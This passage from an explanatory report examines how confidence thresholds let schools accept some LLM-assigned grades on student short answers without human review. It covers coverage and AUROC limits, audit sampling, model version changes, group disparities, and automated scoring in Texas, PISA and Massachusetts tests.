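A practical compromise is to remove the worst questions and then use a pooled threshold for the rest. The school could check 20 accepted answers to each question by hand, and have people grade every answer to a question if three or more of the machine's 20 grades are wrong. In the example above, this rule would remove the question with a 23% risk about 87% of the time, and any particular question with a 3% risk about 2% of the time. The school should then test the pooled threshold on a fresh sample from the remaining questions, because the first sample was used to choose them.

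## How much grading can be automated at a given reliability target?

Suppose an LLM grades 100 answers and gets 78 right, about the average for the larger models on SciEntsBank. A school wants to accept half of the grades without review, with at most 5% of them wrong. The 50 accepted grades can then contain only 2.5 errors, so the other 19.5 of the 22 errors must be among the 50 answers sent for human review. Flagging half of the answers by confidence score must therefore find 89% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from flagging half at random.

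A more accurate grader makes this easier. If the LLM gets 90 answers right, only 7.5 of its 10 errors have to fall in the flagged half. If it gets 95 right, it meets the target with no confidence score at all. For a grader with accuracy *a*, coverage *c* and target risk *ρ*:

- share of errors to catch = 1 − *cρ* ÷ (1 − *a*)

### The most that an AUROC allows

AUROC limits coverage but doesn't determine it. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, a gate that accepts a share *R* of the right grades and a share *W* of the wrong ones needs an AUROC of at least (1 + *R* − *W*) ÷ 2. In the example with 78 right grades, *R* is 47.5 ÷ 78, or 61%, and *W* is 2.5 ÷ 22, or 11%, so the AUROC must be at least 0.75. If the scores of right and wrong grades follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC must be about 0.85. The highest AUROC that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured was 0.728.

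Solving the same inequality for coverage gives a ceiling:

- highest coverage = (2 × AUROC − 1) × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *ρ*)

The formula applies while the grader's error rate is above the target. Coverage also can't exceed *a* ÷ (1 − *ρ*), the limit for a perfect ranking. For a target of 5%, the ceilings are:

| Grader's accuracy | AUROC 0.60 | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 34% | 50% |
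| 78% | 20% | 40% | 61% |
| 85% | 26% | 51% | 77% |
| 90% | 36% | 72% | 95% |
| 93% | 65% | 98% | 98% |

At an AUROC of 0.60, raising accuracy from 70% to 78% adds only three percentage points of coverage, while raising it from 90% to 93% adds 29. Improving accuracy adds the most coverage when the error rate is already close to the target. A real gate can cover far fewer answers than its ceiling, because the ceiling assumes that the score ranks answers as usefully as possible for that one target.

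### Coverage with open-weight models

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report how many grades their seven models could have settled alone at 10% risk. The averages are:

| Models and dataset | Stated confidence | Label probability | Agreement of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, SciEntsBank | 31.0% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Large, Beetle | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Large, RiceChem | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
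| Small, SciEntsBank | 9.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Small, Beetle | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Small, RiceChem | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Even the best average leaves more than two-thirds of the grading to people. At 5% risk, the best runs, all on SciEntsBank, automated about 11% to 20% of the grading.

Stated confidence has a much clearer lead here than it had on AUROC, presumably because the grades these models gave their highest confidence were unusually accurate.

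A model can have better accuracy, calibration error and AUROC than another and still automate fewer grades at the same risk. On SciEntsBank, GPT-OSS-120B had slightly higher accuracy than Llama-3.3-70B (79.1% against 79.0%), a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC (0.656 against 0.602). But at 5% risk it could grade 11.5% of the answers without review, while Llama-3.3-70B could grade 19.5%. The most their AUROCs allowed was about 32% for GPT-OSS-120B and 21% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the Llama model came close to its limit. A school that chose GPT-OSS-120B would have had to read about 860 more of the 10,804 answers.

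Agreement between runs allowed almost no grades to be automated because so many grades were tied. A threshold has to accept or decline all the unanimous grades together. About a quarter of them were wrong, so accepting them exceeded the 10% error limit, and declining them left nothing to accept. No threshold on five votes could have accepted just 0.4% of the grades, so that figure probably depends on the order in which software listed the tied grades before counting how many fit under the limit. If so, the same procedure could have inflated coverage for stated confidence, which has only ten levels.

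Accepting only the grades that a model repeats in all ten runs can still leave 19% of them wrong. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B graded each SciEntsBank answer ten times, and a grade was accepted if a large enough share of the votes agreed. Raising that share from 55% to 95%, which with ten votes means all ten, increased accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% and reduced coverage, the share of answers with an accepted grade, from 98.2% to 85.6%. The grades that the stricter rule removed were right about 52% of the time, so split votes did indicate doubt, but there were too few of them to raise accuracy much.

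With five possible labels instead of two, votes split more often, so the gate could hold back more grades for human review. Coverage fell from 92.8% to 54%, but accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 64.1%, which left more than a third of the accepted grades wrong.

### A university course on Git

Netresearch's research team reached far higher coverage in a study presented at ICALT, a conference on learning technology, and summarized in the company's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*. Eight language models graded 1,056 answers to nine open questions from a bachelor's course on Git, a program for tracking changes to code. When the researchers accepted only high-confidence grades, 94.0% of them matched the human grade, with 80.0% coverage. When they required all eight models to agree, 97.8% matched, with 61.0% coverage.

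The first rule accepts about 845 grades with 51 errors, and the second accepts about 644 with 14. If errors on different answers are independent, 14 errors in 644 put the true error rate below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. Requiring all eight models to agree leaves no threshold to tune, so the figure is less likely to reflect a lucky choice of cut-off.

Accurate grading probably explains more of this result than unusually good confidence scores. Netresearch doesn't give the models' accuracy without the gate, but the ceiling formula narrows the possibilities. To cover 80% of answers at 6% risk, a grader that is right 78% of the time needs an AUROC of at least 0.87, higher than any in the short-answer studies above, while one that is right 90% of the time needs only 0.68. Accuracy near 90% is plausible for this kind of course. Netresearch's *Research That Shapes the Product* (2026) reports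 about 90% agreement for the team's best model on computer science answers from a Leipzig university, after teachers had confirmed ten example grades.

Netresearch sells grading software, so it has an interest in these results. The test was also narrow, with nine questions from one course. Questions about Git commands may have clearer right answers than questions that ask a child to explain evaporation, and this result alone is not enough reason to expect 80% coverage on a different exam.

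### Comparing the studies

| Study and answers | Grader | Result without a gate | Target, and result if different | Coverage | Threshold tested on fresh answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, SciEntsBank | Llama-3.3-70B | 79.0% right | 5% risk | 19.5% | no test reported |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, SciEntsBank | Four large models, average | 78.3% right | 10% risk | 31.0% | no test reported |
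| Cong and colleagues, SciEntsBank | gpt-oss-20b with combined score | 70.4% right | none; about 10% risk | 60% | score yes, threshold no |
| Deng and colleagues, SciEntsBank | Qwen 2.5-72B, ten runs | about 76% right | none; 19% risk | 85.6% | no test reported |
| Netresearch, Git course | One model | not stated | none stated; 6% risk | 80.0% | not stated |
| Netresearch, Git course | Eight models, all agreeing | not stated | none stated; 2.2% risk | 61.0% | no threshold to tune |
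| Raikote and colleagues, data mining | Fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B | QWK 0.67 | QWK 0.80; reached 0.88 | 35.1% | yes, 46 accepted answers |
| Korthals and colleagues, programming | Three OpenAI models, singly and pooled | varied by assignment | none; best F1 | 40–90% of grading time saved | yes, four later assignments |

Coverage alone is not a fair way to rank these systems, because their accepted grades are not equally reliable. 19% of the grades accepted by the gate with the highest coverage were wrong, and any of these systems could reach 100% coverage with a low enough threshold. The QWK result can't be converted into a risk.

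Studies that used the same dataset also differed in how much human-graded data their gates learned from. At 10% risk, Cong and colleagues caught about 80% of the LLM's errors by flagging 40% of the answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues caught 86% but had to flag 69%. However, Cong and colleagues' gate had learned from about 456 human-graded answers drawn from the same pool as the test answers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the model's stated confidence with no graded examples.

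Researchers also read most of the coverage figures off a curve after they knew all the reference grades. The resulting error depends on how many grades were accepted. In the Llama run on SciEntsBank, about 2,100 grades passed at 5% risk, so chance would typically move the measured risk by less than one percentage point on new answers of the same kind. The result from Raikote and colleagues rests on 46 accepted answers, so a few different marks could change it noticeably. They report in their abstract that the system reaches a QWK of at least 0.80 on 35% to 65% of responses across three datasets, but its best result on SciEntsBank was 0.764.

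### What would stronger graders change?

The open-weight models behind most of these figures date from 2024 and 2025. The ceiling formula suggests that a moderately better grader could grade many more answers without review, and results from Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues fit this. With stated confidence on SciEntsBank, their large models were only 3.4 percentage points more accurate than their small ones, but their average coverage at 10% risk was 31%, compared with 9.4% for the small models. Part of the gain came from better ranking, since AUROC was also higher, at 0.639 compared with 0.588.

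Newer models may not be much more accurate on a given exam, however. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared cheap and expensive models as graders on benchmark exams. With a rubric, small models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores were inflated and the graders agreed less with each other. These results show agreement among models, not with teachers, but they suggest that a school with a vague rubric may gain more by rewriting it than by paying for a better model.

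Graded examples can also matter more than the model's size or price. Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on using rubrics to grade short German answers to questions from several sciences. Netresearch, which entered a team, reports that the best open model it trained on graded answers beat the best commercial model it only prompted. A teacher with a new question doesn't have graded answers to train a model on.

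Stronger models may also need different confidence signals. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged AI-written answers about computer code against 510 rubric items, five times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items, so checking for inconsistent verdicts would have flagged only about four. Different models disagreed with each other much more. Across 1,306 judgments, the chance-corrected agreement between pairs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 was between 0.74 and 0.84.

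Disagreement between strong models seems to mark contested cases. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro check 4,052 rubric items on financial reports that three human experts also checked. The models were unanimous on 3,436 items. The experts disagreed on 17% of those items, compared with 60% of the other 616. But because the models were unanimous so often, flagging only the items they disagreed on would have missed 569 of the 940 items that divided the experts.

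None of these three studies measured how many student answers a gate could accept, and results on code and financial reports may not carry over to schoolwork. When researchers had three 2026 models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) grade psychology assignments, the models' stated confidence was useless for finding errors. If a newer model gets 95% of an exam's grades right, a school with a 5% error target can accept them all without confidence scores, but at 88% it still needs a way to choose which grades to review.

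### How much staff time does a gate save?

Coverage of 50% rarely saves half of the grading time, because the answers the gate accepts are likely to be the quick ones to grade. Suppose a school has 1,000 answers and the gate accepts 500. A teacher would have needed 20 seconds for each accepted answer and needs 40 seconds for each flagged one. Grading everything by hand would take 8 hours 20 minutes, while grading only the flagged answers takes 5 hours 33 minutes, a saving of one third.

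The flagged answers may also take longer to grade than they would have in an ordinary pile. A teacher who sees only the doubtful cases has fewer routine answers to compare them with and may hesitate more over each. In the example, the saving falls to 17% at 50 seconds per flagged answer and to zero at 60 seconds.

A school can calculate its own saving from a short trial. If *k* is the time per flagged answer divided by the average time per answer when people grade everything, then:

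- time saved = 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)

| Coverage | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.25 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | −20% | −60% |
| 31% | 31% | 14% | −4% | −38% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% |

At the coverage open-weight models reached under a 5% target, a gate saves no grading time if flagged answers take a quarter longer to grade than the average answer. At 80% coverage, it saves time unless flagged answers take at least five times as long as average. The time savings that Korthals and colleagues report account for flagged answers being slower to grade, but not for any extra delay from grading them separately from the other answers.

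Coverage can also mean the share of grading decisions automated, rather than the share of answers. RiceChem averages 6.6 rubric items per answer, and a teacher has to read the answer if the gate flags any of them. If a gate accepted 80% of the items and flagged the rest independently, only about 23% of the answers would need no human reading. In practice, doubtful items probably cluster in the same answers, which would raise that share. Partial grading also saves the teacher some time on the answers they still have to read.

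Testing the threshold also takes time. With 20% coverage, a school needs about 295 randomly chosen answers to get 59 accepted ones, the fewest that can show a risk below 5%. If the answers come from the exam being graded, people would have graded about 236 of them anyway, so the test adds only 59. On an exam with 10,000 answers, that is little extra work compared with the 2,000 answers the gate accepts. But a class of 30 students answering ten questions produces only 300 answers, so the test would leave five, and the gate could be expected to accept one of them.

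## What makes a tested threshold fail later, or for some students?

A threshold test covers particular questions, students and rubrics, and one version of the model. If any of these changes, the measured risk may no longer hold. The statistical bounds no longer hold either, because they assume that new answers come from the same population as the calibration set. Researchers call a difference between the test answers and later ones a distribution shift.

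Risk can rise when the mix of answers changes, even if the grader handles each kind of answer as before. Gurin Schleifer and Ariely (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that automated graders did well on fully correct and fully incorrect answers but much worse on those in between. This was especially true of LLMs that had seen only a few graded examples. Human graders agreed with each other about equally well across the whole range. Suppose a gate's accepted grades are wrong 20% of the time on partly correct answers and 3% of the time on the rest. If 10% of the accepted answers are partly correct, risk is 4.7%. In a class that has only half learned the topic, that share might be 40%, which would raise risk to 9.8% at the same threshold.

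A new question or rubric can cause a larger change, because the model may misunderstand what earns the mark. Students may also write answers meant to mislead the grader, and testing a threshold on honest answers doesn't measure how often misleading ones would succeed.

### A grader that retrains on teachers' corrections

Raikote and colleagues designed CHiL(L)Grader for exams that change over time. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B on human-graded answers, recalibrated its label probabilities with temperature scaling, and used those probabilities to decide which answers to leave to teachers. The teachers' grades become training examples for the next version of the model. The software mixes them with older examples from similar questions so that the model doesn't forget earlier material, then fits a new temperature.

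The researchers tested the system on answers from a master's course in data mining, on SciEntsBank questions that the model had not seen in training, and on engineering answers. They split each test set into batches and retrained the model after each batch. No teacher took part, so when the gate declined an answer, the software looked up the known human grade.

| Answers | Batch | Coverage | QWK, accepted | QWK, declined |
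|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 1 | 97.7% | 0.721 | not given |
| Data mining | 2 | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| SciEntsBank | 1 | 70.1% | 0.436 | 0.000 |
| SciEntsBank | 2 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank | 3 | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank | 4 | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| Engineering | 1 | 95.9% | 0.589 | 0.441 |
| Engineering | 2 | 92.2% | 0.693 | 0.070 |
| Engineering | 3 | 93.1% | 0.662 | 0.049 |
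| Engineering | 4, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Engineering | 4, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

Only two of the eleven results reach the QWK of 0.80 claimed in the abstract, with coverage of 35.1% and 44.6%. In the engineering result, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 halved coverage and increased QWK from 0.672 to 0.840. But this was the last batch, so the researchers had no later answers on which to test the new threshold.

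The best result, a QWK of 0.882, comes from about 46 accepted answers. The paper's other figures imply that 21 of those grades matched the human grade exactly, 20 were one mark out and 5 were further out. If every difference counts as an error, the risk is 54%. One mark matters less on a ten-mark question than on a two-mark one, but a QWK described as expert-level can occur even when more than half of the accepted grades differ from the human grade.

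In the same figures, the gate accepted 38 of the 89 answers to questions from the training data (43%), but only 8 of the 42 answers to new questions (19%). This is encouraging because the model was much worse on new questions. Before retraining, its QWK over all answers was 0.365 on new questions and 0.705 on familiar ones. However, eight accepted answers are far too few to show that the gate is safe on new questions.

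Retraining also changed how many answers a threshold of 0.4 declined, from 3 of the 130 in the first data-mining batch to 85 of the 131 in the second. QWK on accepted answers rose from 0.458 to 0.882, which the paper attributes to one round of corrections. Without the threshold, though, QWK rose only to 0.719 on familiar questions and 0.474 on new ones. Much of the gain therefore probably came from accepting fewer grades.

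### Two problems in the design

The method, as described, chooses the largest threshold that meets the reliability target. A larger threshold accepts fewer grades, so this rule tends to automate as little as possible. In the earlier invented calibration set of 500 answers, every listed threshold from 0.85 to 0.98 meets a 10% target, but 0.85 accepts 52% of the grades and 0.98 accepts 12%.

In the experiments, the researchers instead tried five thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 and chose the one with the highest QWK among those with practical coverage, typically 35% to 65%. This rule has no reliability target, so it still picks a threshold when none reaches a QWK of 0.80. For data mining, the paper also compares thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 using results from the second batch. The 0.5 threshold had a higher QWK, 0.916, but coverage of only 17.6%. If that comparison influenced the choice of 0.4,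 the QWK of 0.882 was not measured on fresh answers.

A more serious problem arises after retraining, when the system fits its new temperature to the accepted answers. This requires knowing which of those grades were right. The researchers knew because their datasets include a human grade for every answer, but in real use no teacher has graded the accepted ones. The researchers say that working with real instructors would require no changes to the system, but this step would have to change.

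If the software treated its own accepted grades as correct, its accuracy would appear to be 100%. Making every confidence score as high as possible would then minimize calibration error, so the search would choose the lowest temperature it allows, 0.1. With two possible grades, that temperature turns a probability of 0.60 into 0.98, so doubtful grades on the next exam would pass almost any threshold.

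A school could address this by having teachers grade a random sample of the accepted answers and combining it with the declined ones. If teachers grade one in ten of the accepted answers, each sampled answer should count ten times in the calculation, so that the combined set represents the whole exam. Using only the teachers' corrections wouldn't solve the problem, because they come from the answers the model was least confident about.

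### A new version of the model

Even without retraining, a school that uses a commercial service may have to switch models when the provider replaces its model, which can happen several times in a school year. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of LLMs as reviewers of scientific papers, notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. It recommends validating any score threshold against current human decisions for each version.

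In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays in Portuguese and English and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The provider of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, withdrew it partway through the study.

Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. This check needs no human grades, but it shows only that the grading has changed. A school that uses a confidence threshold should also compare the confidence scores, since they could change even if the average grade doesn't.

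An average score can also hide the most important change in a new model version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models as judges of research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific reasons for each. Adjusting the new scores to match the old average can correct a general shift, but it can't restore differences between proposals that now get the same score.

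If a new model version shifts every confidence score but keeps the answers in the same order, the school can shift its threshold to match. Otherwise, the school needs to test the threshold again against human grades. Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge with about 200 calls before relying on it. The check should use the school's own kind of task, because the same Mistral model failed on proposals but could tell pieces of code apart.

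A model's confidence label for the same answer can change between runs, even when the model version stays the same. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded 23 students' programming notebooks five times. The label changed between runs on 9.7% of questions for gpt-5-mini and 7.9% for gpt-5, but on none for gpt-4.1. When the label is unstable, it is partly a matter of chance whether a person reviews the answer.

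A retrained model can grade badly while its gate still accepts many of its grades. When Raikote and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B without mixing in older examples, QWK on the accepted grades fell from 0.863 in one batch to 0.025 in the next, barely better than chance. The gate still accepted 39.7% of the grades.

### Confident mistakes

A threshold can also fail when nothing has changed, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer science and trivia questions, and counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further runs all repeated it. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. Scores based on the entropy of repeated answers detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors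 the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

A second model can help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap is probably larger in yes-or-no grading, where two models that are both wrong always agree.

In extreme cases, high confidence can be a sign of error. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all items, but on only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. A school would notice this if it tested the threshold before using it. If the pattern developed later, perhaps on one new question, teachers would be least likely to see the errors the model was most confident about.

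### Auditing accepted grades at random

Teachers who see only the declined answers can't tell how accurate the machine's grades are on the accepted ones. Between the second and third SciEntsBank batches in the table above, QWK rose from 0.253 to 0.327 on the declined answers but fell from 0.764 to 0.410 on the accepted ones. A teacher who compared the machine's grades with their own on the declined answers would have thought the machine was improving. The researchers could see the fall on the accepted answers only because they had human grades for every answer.

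Teachers can detect a failing threshold by grading a random sample of the accepted answers without seeing the machine's grades, then counting the differences. The sample should include every level of confidence above the threshold, because checking only the answers just above it would miss errors in the grades with the highest confidence.

Suppose a gate accepts 4,000 of the 10,000 answers to an exam. At the 5% risk measured in testing, about 200 of the accepted answers would have wrong grades. A change of model then raises the risk to 15%, or about 600 wrong grades. Teachers don't see the extra errors because they read only the other 6,000 answers. If they audit 100 accepted answers, they should expect about 5 errors before the change and 15 after it. The school could decide in advance to stop using the gate if the audit finds 10 or more. The table shows how often this rule, and similar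 ones for other sample sizes, would raise an alarm.

| Answers audited | Errors needed for an alarm | Alarm if risk is 5% | Alarm if risk is 10% | Alarm if risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% | over 99% |

An audit of 100 answers would probably catch a tripling of the risk but could easily miss a doubling. Auditing 200 would catch a doubling 86% of the time and reduce coverage only from 40% to 38%. The chance of catching an increase depends on the number of answers audited and hardly at all on the number accepted, so auditing a fixed percentage works poorly for small exams. With 46 accepted answers, a 5% audit would cover only two or three. A teacher with one class could combine audits from several tests, as long as the model and the type of question stay the same.

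An audit can also look for a repeated mistake, such as the machine misreading one common phrase. If that mistake accounts for 2% of the accepted grades, teachers need to read 149 accepted answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. They can then search the other answers for the same phrase.

### How a gate can meet its target but fail a group

An audit of the whole exam can still miss a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a school with a 5% target gets these invented results:

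| Students | Answers | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 400 | 12 | 44% | 3% |
| Language learners | 100 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 425 | 17 | 42.5% | 4% |

The gate meets its target overall, but one in five of the language learners' accepted grades is wrong. Their coverage is also lower, so people review a larger share of their answers. This protects them from some machine errors but may delay their marks.

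Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested five datasets of images and text. Overall accuracy rose on all five as the system declined more cases. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose slowly on one dataset, both rose and fell on three, and fell on the fifth.

The dataset where accuracy in the worst group rose slowly is the most similar to short-answer grading, because its task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the system declined half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

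These models had learned shortcuts that work in most cases. In the sentence task, for example, they used words such as "not" as a sign of contradiction. A grading model might similarly use textbook terms as a sign of a correct answer. It would then give wrong grades with high confidence to students who explain the idea in everyday words, and raising the threshold would remove few of those errors.

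Jones and colleagues also worked out when a confidence threshold helps a group. They gave each case a margin, which equals the system's confidence if the system is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy when the system, before any threshold is applied, is right on more than half of the group's cases, and reduces accuracy when it is right on fewer than half. The table applies one threshold to three groups whose curves have the same width but different averages.

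| Accuracy without a gate | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted grades |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gate cuts the error rate from 16% to 4% in the first group, but only from 40% to 32% in the second. In the third group, it lowers accuracy. Few groups of students are likely to have grading accuracy below 50% across a whole exam, but it could happen on a single question or for one type of answer.

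The researchers tried to fix this by training models to do as well as possible on the group on which they did worst. This made accuracy more similar across groups before the models declined any cases, and applying a confidence threshold then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, and a school that only prompts a commercial model can't do it. The school can still test its threshold on each group separately and choose one strict enough for all of them.

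### Language learners and dialects

Errors in automated grading can differ between groups of students, though not always in the direction one might expect. *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier types of grader on German answers from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The most accurate grader showed no discernible gender difference, but it scored students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home slightly too high. It was worse at recognizing wrong answers than right ones, so groups with more wrong answers received more undeserved marks.

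This can happen even if the grader treats every student's wrong answers alike. Suppose it accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A group that answers 70% of questions correctly gains 4.5 percentage points from the first kind of error and loses 3.5 from the second, a net gain of 1 point. A group that answers 40% correctly gains 9 and loses 2, a net gain of 7. The grader would appear to favor the weaker group if we compared average marks, but more of that group's marks are wrong, and students wrongly told they understand something may not get help with it.

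Most of the evidence on LLMs comes from essays, which are often marked partly on language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that an open-weight model's scores on essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, differed consistently from human scores depending on the writer's first language. Overall agreement figures can hide such differences. The study couldn't distinguish bias from real differences in proficiency.

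*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked an LLM to guess writers' language background as well. Its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones when it guessed correctly, but smaller when it guessed incorrectly.

Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to answers without changing whether they were correct. All three changes significantly affected essay grades from both models tested, even though the prompt told the models to ignore style. Grades for mathematics and programming changed little. Short science answers probably fall in between, since they have a definite correct answer but students have to express it in words.

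Evidence on dialect is thinner. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) studied question answering, not grading. It found that models were less accurate on questions in African American English than on questions in Standard American English, and that their explanations used more tentative language. If an LLM grader were similarly tentative about answers in that dialect, a threshold on stated confidence might send more of those answers to human review.

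These studies measured errors in grades or answers, but not which grades would pass a confidence gate. Few studies could have measured that reliably for separate groups. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of LLMs in second-language assessment. Only nine compared subgroups, none compared dialects, and the median subgroup had 34 people. If a gate accepted one answer from each of 34 people and all the grades were right, the true error rate among accepted grades could still be as high as 8.4%, at 95% confidence.

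In the invented example, the threshold accepts 25% of language learners' answers. Showing that the risk for this group is below 5% requires at least 59 accepted answers, so people would have to grade about 236 of the group's answers. A random audit of 200 accepted answers would include only about 12 from language learners, so the school would have to sample them separately.

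## How are confidence thresholds used in real assessment, and what do the rules require?

Texas uses a confidence threshold in grading its state school tests, known as STAAR. In spring 2024, an automated scoring engine graded all 9.69 million written answers in the reading and writing tests. People then graded 28.2% of them, and in those cases the human grade was final.

The engine combines two models for each question, both trained on human-scored answers to that question, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. It is not an LLM that reads a rubric. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

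### How Texas chooses the answers that people score

A separate statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human's score. The agency converts these estimates to percentiles and sends answers with estimates below the 10th percentile to people. People also score a random sample of about 10% of answers, plus those with unusual features, such as many words absent from the training answers.

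Texas sent 16.3% of the short answers to people because of low confidence, rather than 10%. The share was higher because Texas retrained the engine on that spring's answers and sent an answer to a person if either the old or the new version's confidence was below the threshold.

A percentile threshold controls the amount of human work but does not limit the risk of scoring errors. If the engine did badly on a new question, the threshold would still flag only about a tenth of the answers. Policy also sets the total share of answers that people score. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) states that people will score at least 25% of answers, and the 2024 report discusses raising the confidence threshold if needed to reach that share.

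The confidence score does identify harder answers. The table averages the agency's results over eight questions worth one point and eight worth two.

| Short answers | Sample | Two people gave the same score | Engine matched the final human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Random | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| One point | Low confidence | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Two points | Random | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| Two points | Low confidence | 69.4% | 60.4% |

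Since the random sample represents all answers, these figures give a rough estimate for the answers the engine scored alone. On one-point questions, the engine's score differed from the human score on about 2% of those answers, compared with 4.3% of all answers. On two-point questions, the gate reduced the disagreement rate only from 21.5% to about 17%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because Texas had used more than a quarter of the random sample to retrain and check the engine.

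A school with a 5% limit would accept the one-point results and reject the two-point ones. Texas accepts both because it compares the engine with human scorers, who gave different scores to 24% of the two-point answers.

Fixed rules give some answers a zero without human review. These answers include blanks, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish on the English test, and essays that mostly copy the passage. The rules scored about 2% of short answers and 10% of essays.

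### Several scorers in sequence

OMETHI is a system for scoring short answers in international tests such as PISA. It first checks whether an answer's text matches one with a known score. Matching is very accurate but works only for wordings that have come up before. Answers without a match go to more flexible but less accurate automatic scorers, including fine-tuned LLMs, and people score whatever remains.

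In *Down the Cascades of Omethi*, Zehner, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 3.8 million PISA answers in eleven languages, using Youden's index to choose the thresholds. The system reduced manual scoring by 71% on average. By comparison, *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) reports that the simpler text matching in PISA 2018 handled about a quarter of the text answers.

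Agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, was 0.957 over all answers but 0.804 over the automatically scored ones. The higher figure includes the answers that people scored, so it is weak evidence about the risk for an answer that no person read.

The lower kappa, 0.804, is hard to convert into an error rate. If right and wrong answers were equally common, it would mean that about 10% of the automatic scores differed from the human ones. But if the human scores counted as perfect, an overall kappa of 0.957 would imply that only about 3% differed. Both kappas could be right if most of the automatically scored answers to a question had the same score, because this lowers kappa even when there are few errors.

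### The scoring error in Massachusetts

In 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS) were scored incorrectly. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, when the state gives districts preliminary results to check. One essay was off by one point and another by two. A third had a score of zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent gave it a six. The state's contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays.

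*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), explains that in grades 3 to 8 a computer scores every essay and people check 10% of them. As in Texas, the scoring system was trained on human-scored essays. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay. People score all the short answers.

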